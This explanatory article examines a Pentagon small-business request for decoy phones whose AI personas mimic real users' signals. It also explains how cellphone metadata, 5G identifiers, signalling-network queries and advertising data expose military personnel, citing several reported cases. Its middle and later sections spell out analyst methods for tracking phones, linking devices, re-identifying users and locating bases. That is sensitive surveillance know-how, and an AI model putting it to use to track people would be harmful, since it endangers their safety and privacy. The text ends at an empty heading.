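# The Pentagon's plan for decoy cellphones with AI-generated personas

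## What does a cellphone reveal about its user, and to whom?

In September 2026 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) invited small companies to design decoy phones, portable devices that use AI "personas" to produce the cellphone signals of fictitious people. According to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (2026), the department wants to fool adversaries and their AI systems when they search phone traffic to learn the habits of US personnel.

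The plan responds to how much an ordinary phone gives away without anyone listening to a call. Metadata are data about a communication or device, such as time, place, duration and identifiers, rather than what people said or wrote. A phone produces metadata even in a pocket, because an operator must know roughly where the phone is to deliver a call. People often call this automatic output "digital exhaust". In *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the consultant Sherman (2025) applies the phrase especially to persistent identifiers, because they let an analyst join records from different devices and browsing sessions into one profile.

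### The numbers that identify a phone

The subscriber identifier, or IMSI (called the SUPI in 5G), is stored on the SIM and identifies the subscription. It consists of a country code, followed by an operator code and a number for the individual customer. The device identifier, or IMEI, is tied to the handset, so it stays the same when the user changes SIMs. The network also gives each phone a temporary identifier to use over the air in place of the IMSI.

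Apps mostly use a different number, the advertising ID. The phone's operating system supplies it so that advertisers can recognise the same device across apps. The user can reset it.

### From switching on to running apps

In *Reallocation of Temporary Identities*, Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026) had a Samsung S22 perform most of a phone's routine operations on a small 5G test network at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and logged the messages.

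When the user switches the phone on, it selects a cell, opens a radio connection and sends a registration request. The network checks that the SIM is genuine, records the phone's location and issues a temporary identifier. Then the radio connection closes and the phone goes idle.

An idle phone still transmits from time to time. It registers with the network again whenever a timer expires. When a call or text arrives, the network pages the phone by broadcasting its temporary identifier in the cells where the phone may be, and the phone answers through one of them. Apps also make the phone connect through a particular cell when they refresh a feed or fetch mail. A phone full of busy apps therefore gives the network operator a much denser location trail than calls and texts alone would.

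An idle phone reveals less as it moves. Operators group cells into tracking areas, and an idle phone can move between cells in the same area without sending anything. It registers again when it enters a new area. In the NIST test, the phone moved to a second base station in the same tracking area, and the move showed up only when an app had data to send. During a call or a download, the network follows the phone closely because it has to hand the connection from cell to cell. A call also produces a billing record with both numbers, the start time and the duration.

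The NIST log of that test illustrates how little information an observer needs to follow a phone. It contains no call or message content, but over about eleven and a half minutes it records a phone at one base station, then out of reach for a minute and three quarters, then at the other station, then back at the first.

Operator records often locate a phone only roughly, because a cell may cover a few streets in a city centre or many square kilometres in open country. An app with permission to use satellite positioning can locate the phone within metres.

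### What 5G hides

Most 5G privacy work aims to protect against eavesdroppers on the radio link. *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026) describes the main measure. The phone encrypts the customer part of the subscriber identifier with its home operator's public key, and only that operator has the private key needed to decrypt it. The encryption uses new random numbers each time, so two registrations by the same phone look unrelated.

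This protection has large gaps, however. Operators may leave the feature off, or switch it on with a "null" cipher that encrypts nothing. It requires a SIM that supports it, and it doesn't protect phones on 4G networks. The country and operator codes stay readable in every case, because networks need them to route the request. A phone that makes an emergency call through a network with no roaming agreement may also reveal the whole identifier.

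5G also improves temporary identifiers. In 4G, operators chose how often to change them, and many did so too seldom. An identifier then lasted long enough for an eavesdropper to check whether a given subscriber was in the area and where that person had been. Bartock and colleagues list the events after which a 5G network must issue a new one: first registration, registration after a move, and the phone's response to a page. The change remains optional after a routine timer registration or when an app opens a connection. Under a related rule, described in a companion NIST paper, 5G networks no longer page phones by their permanent identifier.

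An attacker who matches a temporary identifier to a permanent one can still follow the phone for as long as the temporary one lasts, according to *5G System Security Analysis* (2021). The paper also notes that the network can request the phone's IMEI, which helps link one user's 4G and 5G connections.

None of this hides anything from the network that serves the phone. The international standard, which iTecSpec's *Identification of mobile subscribers* reproduces, requires that network to be able to match each temporary identifier to its IMSI.

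### Who can see what

The operator serving a phone has the fullest view of its user, including subscriber and device identifiers, the cells it uses, times and call records. The operator's government can usually compel it to share this data. *P3LI5* (2023), a technical proposal for lawful interception on 5G, explains that police need the operator's help because the concealed and temporary identifiers they could pick up over the air are random, and only the operator can link them to a subscriber.

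Intruders inside an operator's systems may see much of the same information. The suspected Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon breached at least nine US telecommunications and broadband companies (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* (Daws, November 2026) reported that another group had used compromised equipment inside Asian operators to intercept selected subscribers' texts, including their content as well as metadata.

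Other outsiders can get a phone's location if they have access to the signalling links that join more than a thousand operators. To connect a call to a customer abroad, operators have to ask each other over these links where that customer is, and an outsider can send a query that looks like a routine one. SS7, the older protocol for these messages, has no way to verify who sent a request. Diameter, which serves 4G and most 5G roaming, supports authentication and encryption, but *Bad Connection*, published by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab in April 2026, found that operators have largely failed to use them.

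Operators sell such access by leasing out their network addresses, and companies that send bulk texts or look up phone numbers pass on queries for paying customers. The Intercept (2023) reported that holders of access can resell it through several layers of leases, which hides the final user. It also described a seven-month tracking campaign through the network of a state-owned Vietnamese operator. Citizen Lab traced a November 2024 attempt to locate a company executive through several 3G and 4G networks. It also traced a separate campaign that sent texts with hidden commands instructing the SIM card to report its location.

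US networks have the same weakness. A report that the US cybersecurity agency CISA commissioned in 2022 concluded that they "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". CISA withheld it for four years, until EPIC, a US privacy group, obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026. (Salt Typhoon is a poor example of this particular weakness. Former officials told Gallagher that the group used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, and broke in by other means.)

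A false base station works only at close range, but its owner needs no contract with anyone. Phones connect to the strongest station that broadcasts as their operator, so a portable transmitter posing as that operator can collect identifiers from nearby phones. If a 5G phone has concealment switched on, the transmitter gets the country and operator codes, but the rest of the identifier is encrypted. Older networks offer less protection. Ericsson engineers point out that temporary identifiers work well against someone who only listens, but an attacker who also transmits can exploit the moments when a 2G, 3G or 4G phone has to send its IMSI in plain text.

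Buyers of app data get an advertising ID with coordinates and a time, but no IMSI or call records. *Surveillance Technologies Are Imbedded Into the Fabric of Modern Life* (Hazelrig, 2023) traces this data to the software kits from other companies that developers build into their apps. The average app contains 18.2 of these kits, and a kit may have access to everything the app can reach. Advertising auctions spread the data further. When an app has an ad space to fill, the auction sends details of the user and the device to many potential bidders, whether or not the user ever sees an ad. Hazelrig cites a 2022 estimate from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that these auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day. The figure is several years old, and many of those exposures must repeat the same location, but even a small fraction of them would show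 where most people went during the day.

### Why roaming is the hard case

In its solicitation, the Department of Defense singles out the use of foreign networks as an espionage risk. A roaming phone has to register with an operator that answers to the host government, and that operator can log it like any local phone.

5G concealment does not change this. Bartock and colleagues write that a roaming subscriber's identity stays protected whatever the visited network's capabilities, since the home operator does the decrypting. That is right about eavesdroppers on the radio link. But once the home operator has authenticated the phone, the visited network receives the permanent identifier, as *5G System Security Analysis* makes clear. (The base station does not get it; the core of the visited network does.)

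A visitor's phone sends its country and operator codes unencrypted, which marks it as foreign and may be enough to pick out one person in a district with few foreigners. Older networks expose more, because a phone that reaches a new serving network has to send its whole IMSI unencrypted. Roaming also depends on signalling links between operators, and some operators register a visiting phone on 3G and 4G at once, which lets an attacker switch to whichever protocol has weaker defences.

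A local SIM would remove the foreign codes and much of the cross-border signalling. The host operator would still see every cell the phone connected to and every call, and if the user kept the same handset, its IMEI would link the new SIM to the old one.

### One phone over 24 hours

This table shows an invented phone with an American SIM, roaming in a foreign city. The times and cells are also invented, but the records are of the kinds described above.

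| Time | What happens | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:30 | Phone lies idle on a charger | Timer registrations and app connections, all in cell A | Local operator |
| 06:40 | User opens a weather app with an ad | Advertising ID, precise coordinates, time | Ad companies and their customers |
| 07:20–07:50 | User drives across town | App connections in cells B, C and D; registration in a new tracking area | Local operator |
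| 08:00 | User switches the phone off | Sign-off in cell E, then nothing | Local operator |
| 12:10 | User switches it on | Registration in cell E with subscriber identifier and IMEI | Local operator |
| 12:15 | User calls another American SIM | Both numbers, start time, four minutes, cell E | Local and home operators |
| 17:30–18:00 | User drives back | App connections in cells D, C, B and A | Local operator |
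| 18:40 | An outsider sends a location query over the signalling links | Cell A, time | The outsider; perhaps operators' logs |
| 21:15 | A text arrives | Sender's number, time, cell A | Local and home operators |

The phone stays in cell A overnight, so its user probably sleeps there, and the weather app narrows the location to a building. The country code suggests the user is American. At 08:00 the phone disconnects from the network in cell E, and four hours later it reconnects there, as expected at a workplace that bans phones. If a dozen other American phones disconnect in cell E at about the same hour, the analyst has probably found a sensitive site and a partial list of its staff. The lunchtime call links the user to one more person.

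The operator's records don't contain the advertising ID, but an analyst with both sets of data could likely match them, because few other devices will have travelled from cell A to cell E and back at those times. The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Environment* (2025) makes the general point that data points that may seem insignificant individually can together reveal sensitive or even classified information.

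Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from who transmits, when, where and how much, without reading the content. It is much older than the cellphone. The US Navy used it in the Second World War to locate Japanese ships.

One day of phone records supports only weak conclusions, since a phone that goes silent for a morning could just as easily have a flat battery as be in a secure office. Weeks of records show a pattern of life, the regular routine of a person, group or site. An analyst can then look for breaks in that pattern. The solicitation, as Military Times quotes it, warns that adversaries do this to spot VIP visits or preparations for a mission, and that they map sensitive facilities from places where phones cluster or fall silent.

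## What did the Pentagon ask for?

To counter this threat, the department asked for what its solicitation calls a "digital exhaust deception system", a small box that emits the signals of people who don't exist. All publicly known details come from one article by Michael Peck in Military Times, dated 4 September 2026. Military Times also circulated the article to Army Times, Air Force Times, Marine Corps Times and Navy Times, so the five outlets share a single account. Peck quotes some phrases from the solicitation and paraphrases the rest, including most of the numbers.

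### The device

Each device must run at least two personas, and eventually four or more. It should weigh under 2 pounds (about 0.9 kilograms) and have a battery life of up to 36 hours. The solicitation's two examples of the final hardware are a box the size of a Wi-Fi router for a team and a puck-sized one for an individual.

The device must send out fake signals and also "mimic realistic patterns of life to defeat automated network analysis". Peck reports that the minimum goal is to defeat basic traffic analysis and the final goal is to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI.

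Behavioural tracking is much harder to evade than basic traffic analysis. Basic traffic analysis might mean counting the phones in a cell or flagging the ones that go silent together, and a decoy that registers, sits idle and connects at plausible hours could probably evade it. Behavioural tracking software learns over weeks how people use their phones and flags whatever doesn't fit. Peck's article mentions no pass mark for either goal, such as how long a persona must go unnoticed or which software it must evade. Evading behavioural tracking, the final goal, will also get harder, because the software will have improved by the time a device is finished.

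The final goal is an example of a wider strategy. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) argues that the rise of AI analysis of large datasets makes corrupting the data a military option.

The battery figure, "up to 36 hours," is unclear. It sounds like a maximum, though a buyer would normally set a minimum, and it may be the target for later versions. Either way, a pattern of life takes weeks to emerge, so somebody would have to recharge or replace the device many times without its personas going offline at odd moments.

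It is also unclear what the personas should do all day, because the dangers described in the solicitation call for different behavior. To hide preparations for a mission, personas would have to keep up an ordinary routine while the real phones departed from theirs. To hide a sensitive building, they would have to replace the signals lost when staff switch off their phones at the door, or create a false cluster of phones somewhere else. If staff switch off a dozen phones at one site every morning, replacing each with a persona would take six devices at the minimum specification of two personas each, or three devices with four personas each.

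Peck also doesn't say which generations of network the device should work on, or whether it would register with a local operator as a paying subscriber's phone would. Registration matters a great deal abroad, where the host operator's records are a large part of the danger. A device that only transmitted phone-like signals might fool someone nearby with a radio receiver, but it would add no subscribers to the operator's database.

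### Personas and "personalities"

The solicitation asks for "personas" that generate cellphone signals mimicking how real people behave. The headline and opening of Peck's article call them AI-generated "personalities", but they are probably not chatbots that phone each other. Peck notes that the solicitation doesn't specifically mention AI-created people chatting on their phones.

A persona here probably describes a pattern of phone use more than a character. It would need identifiers and a set of habits that determine when and where the phone connects and how much data it uses. An earlier research project, GHOST, used the word in much the same way. According to its award abstract from NSF, the US government's science funder, GHOST aimed to protect people on untrusted 5G networks by swapping their subscriber and device identifiers "along with usage patterns, or personas". GHOST shuffled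 what the network could see of real users, whereas the decoy phone would add invented ones.

A company could still propose personas that call and text, since a phone user who never contacts anyone is unusual. But the calls would not need convincing conversation to fool an analyst who has only metadata.

The solicitation also requires companies to list any proprietary software needed for "AI-enabled mission planning and operations", and the final product includes "mission management software". This suggests that a person would decide what the personas should do in an operation and software would work out the details, though Peck's article doesn't describe how the work would be divided.

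### How far a topic is from a device

The request is a "topic" in Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme that pays small companies to develop technology in phases. The Department of War's *Funding Overview* describes topics as a way to buy research that advances the state of the art, rather than a specific system or piece of hardware. The decoy phone topic is more concrete, with a weight limit and battery life, but it is still an invitation to propose research and does not commit the department to buying any devices.

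The programme had only just restarted. It had paused in fiscal year 2026, and on 13 April President Trump signed a law that extends it to 30 September 2031, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*.

New topics now come out on the first Wednesday of each month, so the decoy phone topic very likely appeared on 2 September 2026, two days before Peck's article. The department accepted proposals from 23 September to 21 October. An earlier topic from US Special Operations Command, *Advanced Stand-Off Detection of Concealed Materials (ASDCM)* (2026), followed the same schedule. It was published on 1 July, opened three weeks later and closed four weeks after that.

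During the first three weeks, called the "pre-release" period, the department publishes the names and contact details of the people who wrote the topic, and companies may question them directly. Once the department starts accepting proposals, companies can only send written questions through its online portal, which posts the questions and answers publicly, without names. If bidders asked how the device should connect to a network, the answer may be there.

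The work itself has three phases:

- In Phase I, a company produces a design concept and algorithms.
- In Phase II, it builds a prototype.
- In Phase III, it delivers finished software and "hardened decoy box form factors", meaning the router-sized and puck-sized devices.

A company can drop out at each step. Phase II funding depends on Phase I results, and usually only Phase I winners can apply, according to *AI/ML-Generated Decoy Networks*, a different SBIR topic reproduced in the contract database HigherGov. According to AFWERX (2026), the Air Force's innovation arm, a company may sometimes go straight to Phase II if it has already completed a feasibility study outside the programme. Peck does not mention whether the decoy phone topic allows this.

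Peck gives no budget for the decoy phone, but the sums listed for other Pentagon topics are small by military standards. HigherGov's *Silencing with Acoustic Rainbow Emitters (SWARE)* (2025) estimates $50,000 to $250,000 for Phase I of one Special Operations topic, and at least $750,000 for the next phase. Granted AI, a site that tracks funding, puts a 2026 Air Force topic at $140,000. For a problem close to this one, Inknowvation lists a $996,726 Phase II award from DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, to the company Kryptowire for a system that watches for malicious activity on foreign-owned 5G networks. If the decoy phone follows the usual pattern, a Phase I award could pay for a few engineers for some months.

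Most proposals don't win an award. AFWERX reports that over the last two fiscal years the Air Force received about 10,000 to 12,000 proposals a year and made roughly 1,200 to 1,800 awards, which implies a success rate between 10% and 18%. Those figures cover the whole Air Force programme, and the odds could be quite different for a narrow topic with few qualified bidders.

Projects become equipment in Phase III, which must be funded from outside the SBIR budget. The Department of War's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization* (2026) announced a scheme called Accelerated Research for Transition to help successful Phase II projects reach Phase III with additional capital, though a project that finds no buyer still ends with a prototype.

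HigherGov's database lists a duration of six months to a year for the Air Force topic. If the department signed Phase I contracts for the decoy phone in early 2027 and they ran that long, Phase II could start no earlier than the second half of 2027. A working prototype before 2028 looks unlikely unless a company has already partly built one.

According to the solicitation, companies could also use the technology to protect their staff, valuable assets and trade secrets from commercial spying. This is weak evidence of any plan to sell them decoy phones, because SBIR topics commonly include a passage on civilian uses, as the Air Force topic does. Whether a company could lawfully put invented subscribers on a public network is a separate question.

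### After the deadline

As of early December 2026, the public record outside the department's portal did not include the topic's full text, its number, the office behind it or any award. The portal is the official source for the text and may still have it. Most copies of SBIR topics on other websites date from before September, so the topic's absence from them means little. It is also unsurprising that no award was known only six weeks after the deadline.

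The decoy phone topic probably belongs to Release 6, judging by its closing date. On DARPA's *Active announcement topics*, most of the topics that closed on 21 October have codes beginning DPA26BZ06 (the agency, the year and, it seems, the sixth release of 2026). The Special Operations topic that closed on 19 August has the code SOC26BZ04, and DARPA's topics that closed that day also have the number 04. The decoy phone topic's code would start with the letters of whichever agency sponsored it.

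That agency is almost certainly not DARPA. Its 2026 SBIR topics are numbered 001 to 029 without a gap, and none describes a decoy phone.

The sponsor remains unknown, though Special Operations Command is a plausible guess. The Washington Times (2026) quoted its commander, Admiral Bradley, on "digital exhaust" in a speech that May, and MeriTalk's *SOCOM Seeks Tech to Hide Commercial Vehicle Data* describes the command's search for ways to protect its vehicles from tracking. But the phrase "digital exhaust" is widely used (Sherman used it before the Senate), and any part of the department that sends people abroad has the same problem with phones.

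### Other requests for personas and decoys

The Pentagon has asked for invented people before, and the decoy phone is easy to mistake for a continuation of those projects. In 2024, Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the most secretive US missions, included convincing online personas in a 76-page technology wish list. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* reports that each persona was to look like a unique person who does not exist, with several facial expressions, ID-quality photographs, and "selfie" video with a matching fake background. Troops would use the personas to gather information from public online forums.

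Both requests involve fake personas meant to get past automated detection. The social media persona has a face and a voice because other users will look at it, and it helps its operator collect information. A decoy phone's persona doesn't need a face or a voice because the people it has to fool will see only network records. Its purpose is to keep them from learning about someone else.

The second request concerns propaganda. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a Special Operations Command list of technology to acquire over the next five to seven years. The list included AI agents, or several language models working together, to increase the scale of influence operations overseas and "suppress dissenting arguments". A spokesperson told Biddle that the department requires human oversight of its AI tools and that these operations do not target the American public. Such a system succeeds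 if its messages change what people think, whereas the decoy phone carries no message and works best if nobody notices it. Both earlier documents were wish lists, while the decoy phone topic had a deadline for proposals.

An Air Force SBIR topic from May 2025 comes much closer. In it, the Air Force asked for software that generates decoy computer networks, with simulated users and data flows, realistic enough to deceive a sophisticated state-sponsored hacker. The software could learn from live networks and then change over time as a real network would. Hackers who broke in would waste time and reveal their methods to the defenders. The Air Force wanted a prototype running in a realistic test environment by the end of Phase II and a product ready for operations in Phase III.

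The main difference is who controls the network. The Air Force would build and own its decoy network and record everything that happened inside it. A decoy phone would have to operate on someone else's network, possibly one run by the adversary it is meant to fool, and the operator could compare it with every other phone it serves. The phone's owner would get no report on whether the deception had worked. The Air Force had struggled even with the advantage of owning the network. Its topic describes past decoy networks as too burdensome to create and largely ineffective against expert hackers, who could too easily identify them as fake.

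## How do analysts find people and bases in phone data?

The Pentagon assumes in its solicitation that adversaries search phone data for US personnel. Public evidence supports this, though the evidence of how much the data expose people is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has died as a result. Most of the methods are simple, and an analyst can learn a great deal by counting which phones appear where.

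### What Congress heard in October 2025

On 7 October 2025, GAO completed a report on the traces that military personnel leave in publicly accessible data. It illustrated the danger with four invented scenarios, in which adversaries predict an aircraft carrier's route, copy equipment from leaked training material, track down a service member's family and follow a senior officer to a conference. GAO drew on things its investigators had found, such as live ship positions in online forums. Pentagon officials called the scenarios realistic and said they had seen adversaries target family members during deployments. GAO gives no dates or numbers for those incidents.

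The conference scenario is closest to the problem the decoy phone addresses. In it, the officer installs a game for a child, and the game has permission to read the phone's location, contacts and messages. GAO covered only data that outsiders can find, buy or steal and post online, so it did not assess operators' own records or location queries over signalling links. Its firmest findings are that, of the ten military organisations it examined, nine did not train staff consistently on these risks and eight had not assessed the threat in all the required areas.

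A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the same day. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Threats and Challenges Posed to DOD Personnel and Operations from Adversarial Access* (2026), includes testimony from two executives whose companies sell protection against phone tracking, so they had a commercial interest in the threat. One of them, Michael Stokes of Ridgeline International, described how an adversary's search works. He said that software learns people's patterns and automatically investigates any departure from them, and then a person reviews the case. His examples of triggers were a day without a phone, synchronised travel by people who should have no connection, and a route that doesn't fit a person's supposed group.

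Stokes also said that Ridgeline had followed commercial advertising data from the Pentagon, Dulles Airport and military installations. It found phones with Chinese-language settings that visited Chinese embassies and also followed the same groups of people. Stokes concluded that Chinese intelligence officers probably do this often. The example is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't include the number of phones, and many people with Chinese-language phones have ordinary reasons to visit an embassy and fly from Dulles. It is better evidence that a private company could run this kind of search around the Pentagon using commercial data.

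### Four cases

The best-documented case is an investigation by Wired and two German news organisations, described in *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies to Nuclear Vaults* (Cameron and Mehrotra, 2024). A US data broker gave the journalists a free sample of 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. According to a letter from 14 members of Congress, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), 12,313 of those devices appeared to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

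At Büchel Air Base, which reportedly stores US nuclear weapons, the sample contained 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices, according to figures quoted by Lawfare. That is about 200 signals per device, enough to show routines. Sherman told the Senate that phones also travelled from US barracks to workplaces, grocery shops and bars, and that four went from Ramstein Air Base to brothels. Someone could use the brothel visits to find people to blackmail.

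The broker, based in Florida, said the German data came from Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising company, but Eskimi denied this. CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* treats the Lithuanian sale as established, but Wired concluded that it was still unclear how companies had collected and shared the data. No public evidence shows that a hostile state obtained this dataset, though a free sample would not have been hard to get.

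Reuters' *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) describes how a hacker working for the Mexican drug cartel tracked an FBI official in Mexico City in 2018. The case came to light through the US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy and picked out the official. The hacker then used the official's phone number to get the phone's location and the calls made and received, and used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. The cartel then intimidated or killed potential informants.

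Some of this account comes from a person who contacted the FBI about the cartel's hacker, and the public version of the audit is redacted. It is also unclear how much the phone contributed, because the cameras alone could have identified some victims. Still, the case illustrates a danger that location data alone would not create. The official was easy to identify, and the people in danger were the official's contacts.

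The phone's role is more doubtful in the third case. Just after midnight on 1 January 2023, Ukrainian rockets destroyed a school building in Makiivka, in occupied eastern Ukraine, where Russia had housed newly mobilised soldiers. Russia's defence ministry said 89 people died, while Ukraine claimed several hundred. The ministry said the main cause was that soldiers had used their phones despite a ban, which gave away their position. Some Russian war bloggers rejected this and blamed commanders for packing so many men into one building. The ministry had an obvious reason to blame the soldiers, and informers or drones could also have found them. Phone tracking is plausible here, but nobody has published evidence that confirms it or rules it out.

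The fourth case comes from the war that began when the US and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) reported that Middle Eastern mobile networks had blocked a wave of SS7 location requests aimed at specific roaming phones. The requests came before the attack and in the first days of the war. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab linked at least some of them to an Iranian operator. The New York Times later reviewed the data too, according to L'Orient Today.

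Iran may also have used advertising data. A US official told the Financial Times that actors linked to Iran had used advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. One source said they wanted to identify hotels where US government staff and contractors were staying. Iran and allied militias hit several hotels in the Middle East, including the Crowne Plaza in Manama, Bahrain.

Phone data may have helped Iran target the hotels, but this is disputed. A US official called any claim that data tracking played a significant role in attacks "a departure from the facts". The record of blocked requests can't settle the dispute, because it shows that someone was looking but doesn't cover requests that got through. Iran also had other ways to find the hotels. Some guests had posted hotel reviews, and a public spending database listed the Crowne Plaza's contracts with the Department of Defense.

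US Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, told Congress in April that it had received "multiple threat reports" about an adversary using commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel. That wording would cover surveillance alone, although members of Congress present it in their letter as confirmation that adversaries were using the data to target troops. Central Command did not name the adversary. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, considers Iran the most likely, with China and Russia as the alternatives.

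The military has since closed part of this gap. In early September the Air Force, Army, Navy and Special Operations Command said they had disabled advertising IDs on at least some of their devices, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US military turns off location trackers on devices*. An advertising technology specialist told Reuters that this would keep the devices out of bulk data sales, but that apps could still expose people in more complicated ways. Personal phones are a larger gap. Central Command does not ban them, and Stokes told the Financial Times that government employees often prefer their own phone to a secure one, or carry both.

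### Learning what is normal

To find unusual behaviour, an analyst first needs a baseline, a record of each phone's usual activity. With operator records, the analyst can count how often a phone appears in each cell at each hour of the week. The baseline can also include how often the phone makes calls, whom it contacts and how long it normally stays silent.

The analyst converts the counts into probabilities. If a phone was in cell E on 19 of the last 20 weekday mornings, the baseline gives it a 95% chance of being there tomorrow. A common way to measure departures from the baseline is to score each observation as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is its probability under the baseline. An event with a probability of one half scores 1, and an event with a probability of about one in a thousand scores 10. The analyst adds up each phone's scores over a day and looks at the phones with the highest totals.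 The analyst should also compare each phone with others nearby, since otherwise a public holiday would flag a large share of the city's phones.

A gap in a phone's records can also be an anomaly. Suppose background apps cause a phone to leave a record in 95% of weekday morning hours. Four silent hours in a row may still occur on roughly one morning in a hundred, because a single flat battery can account for all four. If the hours were independent, the chance would be only 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

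A group of phones that goes silent together is much more revealing than one silent phone. If 12 phones each have an independent 1% chance of a silent morning, the chance that all of them go silent on the same morning is one in 10²⁴, so the silence must have a common cause. It could be a network fault, but the analyst can check whether other phones in the same cell kept working.

If the same 12 phones go silent every working day, analysts treat that silence as normal and look for changes in the routine, such as half of the phones staying silent overnight. Changes in routine can also be visible outside phone records. A 2022 GAO list of public clues to a coming deployment, which Sherman cited in his testimony, included a sudden drop in social media activity.

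*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined an app that police used in Xinjiang and documented a police system that works on this principle. The system tracked people partly through their phones and alerted officers to irregularities, such as a person using a phone registered to someone else. It monitored Chinese residents rather than foreign troops, but its use is good evidence that a Chinese agency has run such searches on a large population.

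### Phones that travel together

In a co-travel search, an analyst looks for phones that repeatedly appear in the same places at the same times. The analyst usually starts with one known phone, because checking every pair among 10 million phones would take about 50 trillion comparisons. For each stop on that phone's route, the analyst lists all the phones that were in the same cell within, say, ten minutes of the stop, then keeps those that appear on several lists.

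Commuters are the main source of false matches, since hundreds of strangers may ride the same train every morning. Analysts therefore give more weight to unusual trips than to routine ones. If two phones travel to a remote valley at 3 a.m. and return together, their owners are probably connected.

Carrying a secure phone next to a personal one is risky because their locations will match on almost every trip, and the personal phone may already be linked to a name.

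The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a set of tools called CO-TRAVELER for finding people in phone data, according to The Washington Post's *NSA tracking cellphone locations worldwide, Snowden documents show* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013). The tools looked for phones that moved together, nearby phones that switched off and on together, and new phones that connected soon after another phone in the area had gone out of use. The last two patterns arise when people try to avoid surveillance, so these precautions helped the NSA find them.

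### Recognising an old user on a new phone

Someone who buys a new handset and a new SIM gets new identifiers but keeps most of their habits. To find them, an analyst lists the phones that first appeared around the time the old one vanished and compares each one's baseline with the old phone's. If a new phone is in the same cell as the old one overnight, is in the same second cell on weekdays, and is used to call the same three numbers, it very probably belongs to the same person.

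*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) measured how distinctive people's movements are, using 15 months of operator records for 1.5 million people in a European country. The records gave locations only to the nearest antenna and times only to the hour, but four randomly chosen points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people.

A few points can identify someone because each one rules out most of the people who are left. If each point rules out 98% of them, four points reduce 1.5 million people to 1,500,000 × 0.02⁴, or about 0.24 people. The researchers found that uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

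To name a phone's user by the study's method, an analyst must first know four times and places for that person from another source, such as a dated photograph, a hotel booking or a few days of watching a building. The 95% figure is therefore not the share of phone users an analyst could name. The study also tested only whether the points matched a single trail within one dataset, which is easier than matching a phone in last month's data to the same phone in this month's. For a soldier with a regular home and workplace, though, property records or social media may supply enough times and places.

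Restricting the sale of data from bases does little to prevent this. A data broker once told Sherman that its policy barred it from selling location points on a military base, but it could sell the same people's locations everywhere else. A buyer would see a phone leave a house each morning, disappear near the gate and reappear in the evening.

### Finding a base on the map

To find a site rather than a person, an analyst divides the map into small squares and counts the different phones in each square at each hour. A barracks has many phones at night, while an office has them only by day. A secure building may appear as an empty area, with phones approaching from all sides and disappearing at its edge. Advertising data suit this work better than operator records because they give more precise locations.

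Fitness apps have exposed bases in much the same way. Strava, an app that records runs and bicycle rides, published a map of its users' activity, and by early 2018 researchers were using it to spot what looked like US troops jogging around outposts in Afghanistan. People have kept recording workouts at bases despite warnings. In August 2026 Sky News found that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at military sites in Central Command's area, according to Task & Purpose. The outlet's *Sailors and Marines advised to hide military ties on social media* reported that some of the routes were at sites in Bahrain and Jordan that Iran targeted during the war.

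An analyst who knows the location of one base can find others by tracking the phones seen there. In 2016 a contractor showed officers of Joint Special Operations Command how to do this with commercial data. The contractor selected phones seen at US bases associated with special operations units and followed them abroad to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, which US special operations and allied forces were reportedly using as a staging area. The phones' earlier visits to the bases were enough to link the factory to the military, even if nothing about the site looked military.

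The same method could also find people who have dispersed to avoid detection. During the Iran war, the US moved some personnel from bases into hotels, and an adversary with a list of phones from the bases could have looked for those phones in the hotels.

### SKYNET

In these examples, the analyst decides what to look for. In SKYNET, the best-documented early use of machine learning on phone metadata, the NSA had software learn this from known cases. The Intercept published slides about the programme in 2015. The NSA wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan and had metadata from about 55 million phones there. It gave the software information about each phone's travel, contacts and use, including suspicious habits such as frequent power-downs, SIM swaps and receiving calls without making any. A "random forest", which combines the votes of many decision trees, then scored phones by how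 closely they resembled those of known couriers.

The NSA had only seven known couriers for training and testing its software, according to Grothoff and Porup's (2016) Ars Technica article, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. The agency trained the software on six and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 other people. With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of everyone else. Another version reduced this to 0.008%. Seven examples are far too few to reliably estimate how many couriers such software would miss.

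Even the better version would have flagged about 4,400 innocent people out of 55 million, and the other version about 99,000. One of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan's job involved interviewing militant leaders, so his phone moved like a courier's. The slides do not show that a high score led to a drone strike, so they do not fully support the headline on Grothoff and Porup's article.

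### Why most alarms can be false

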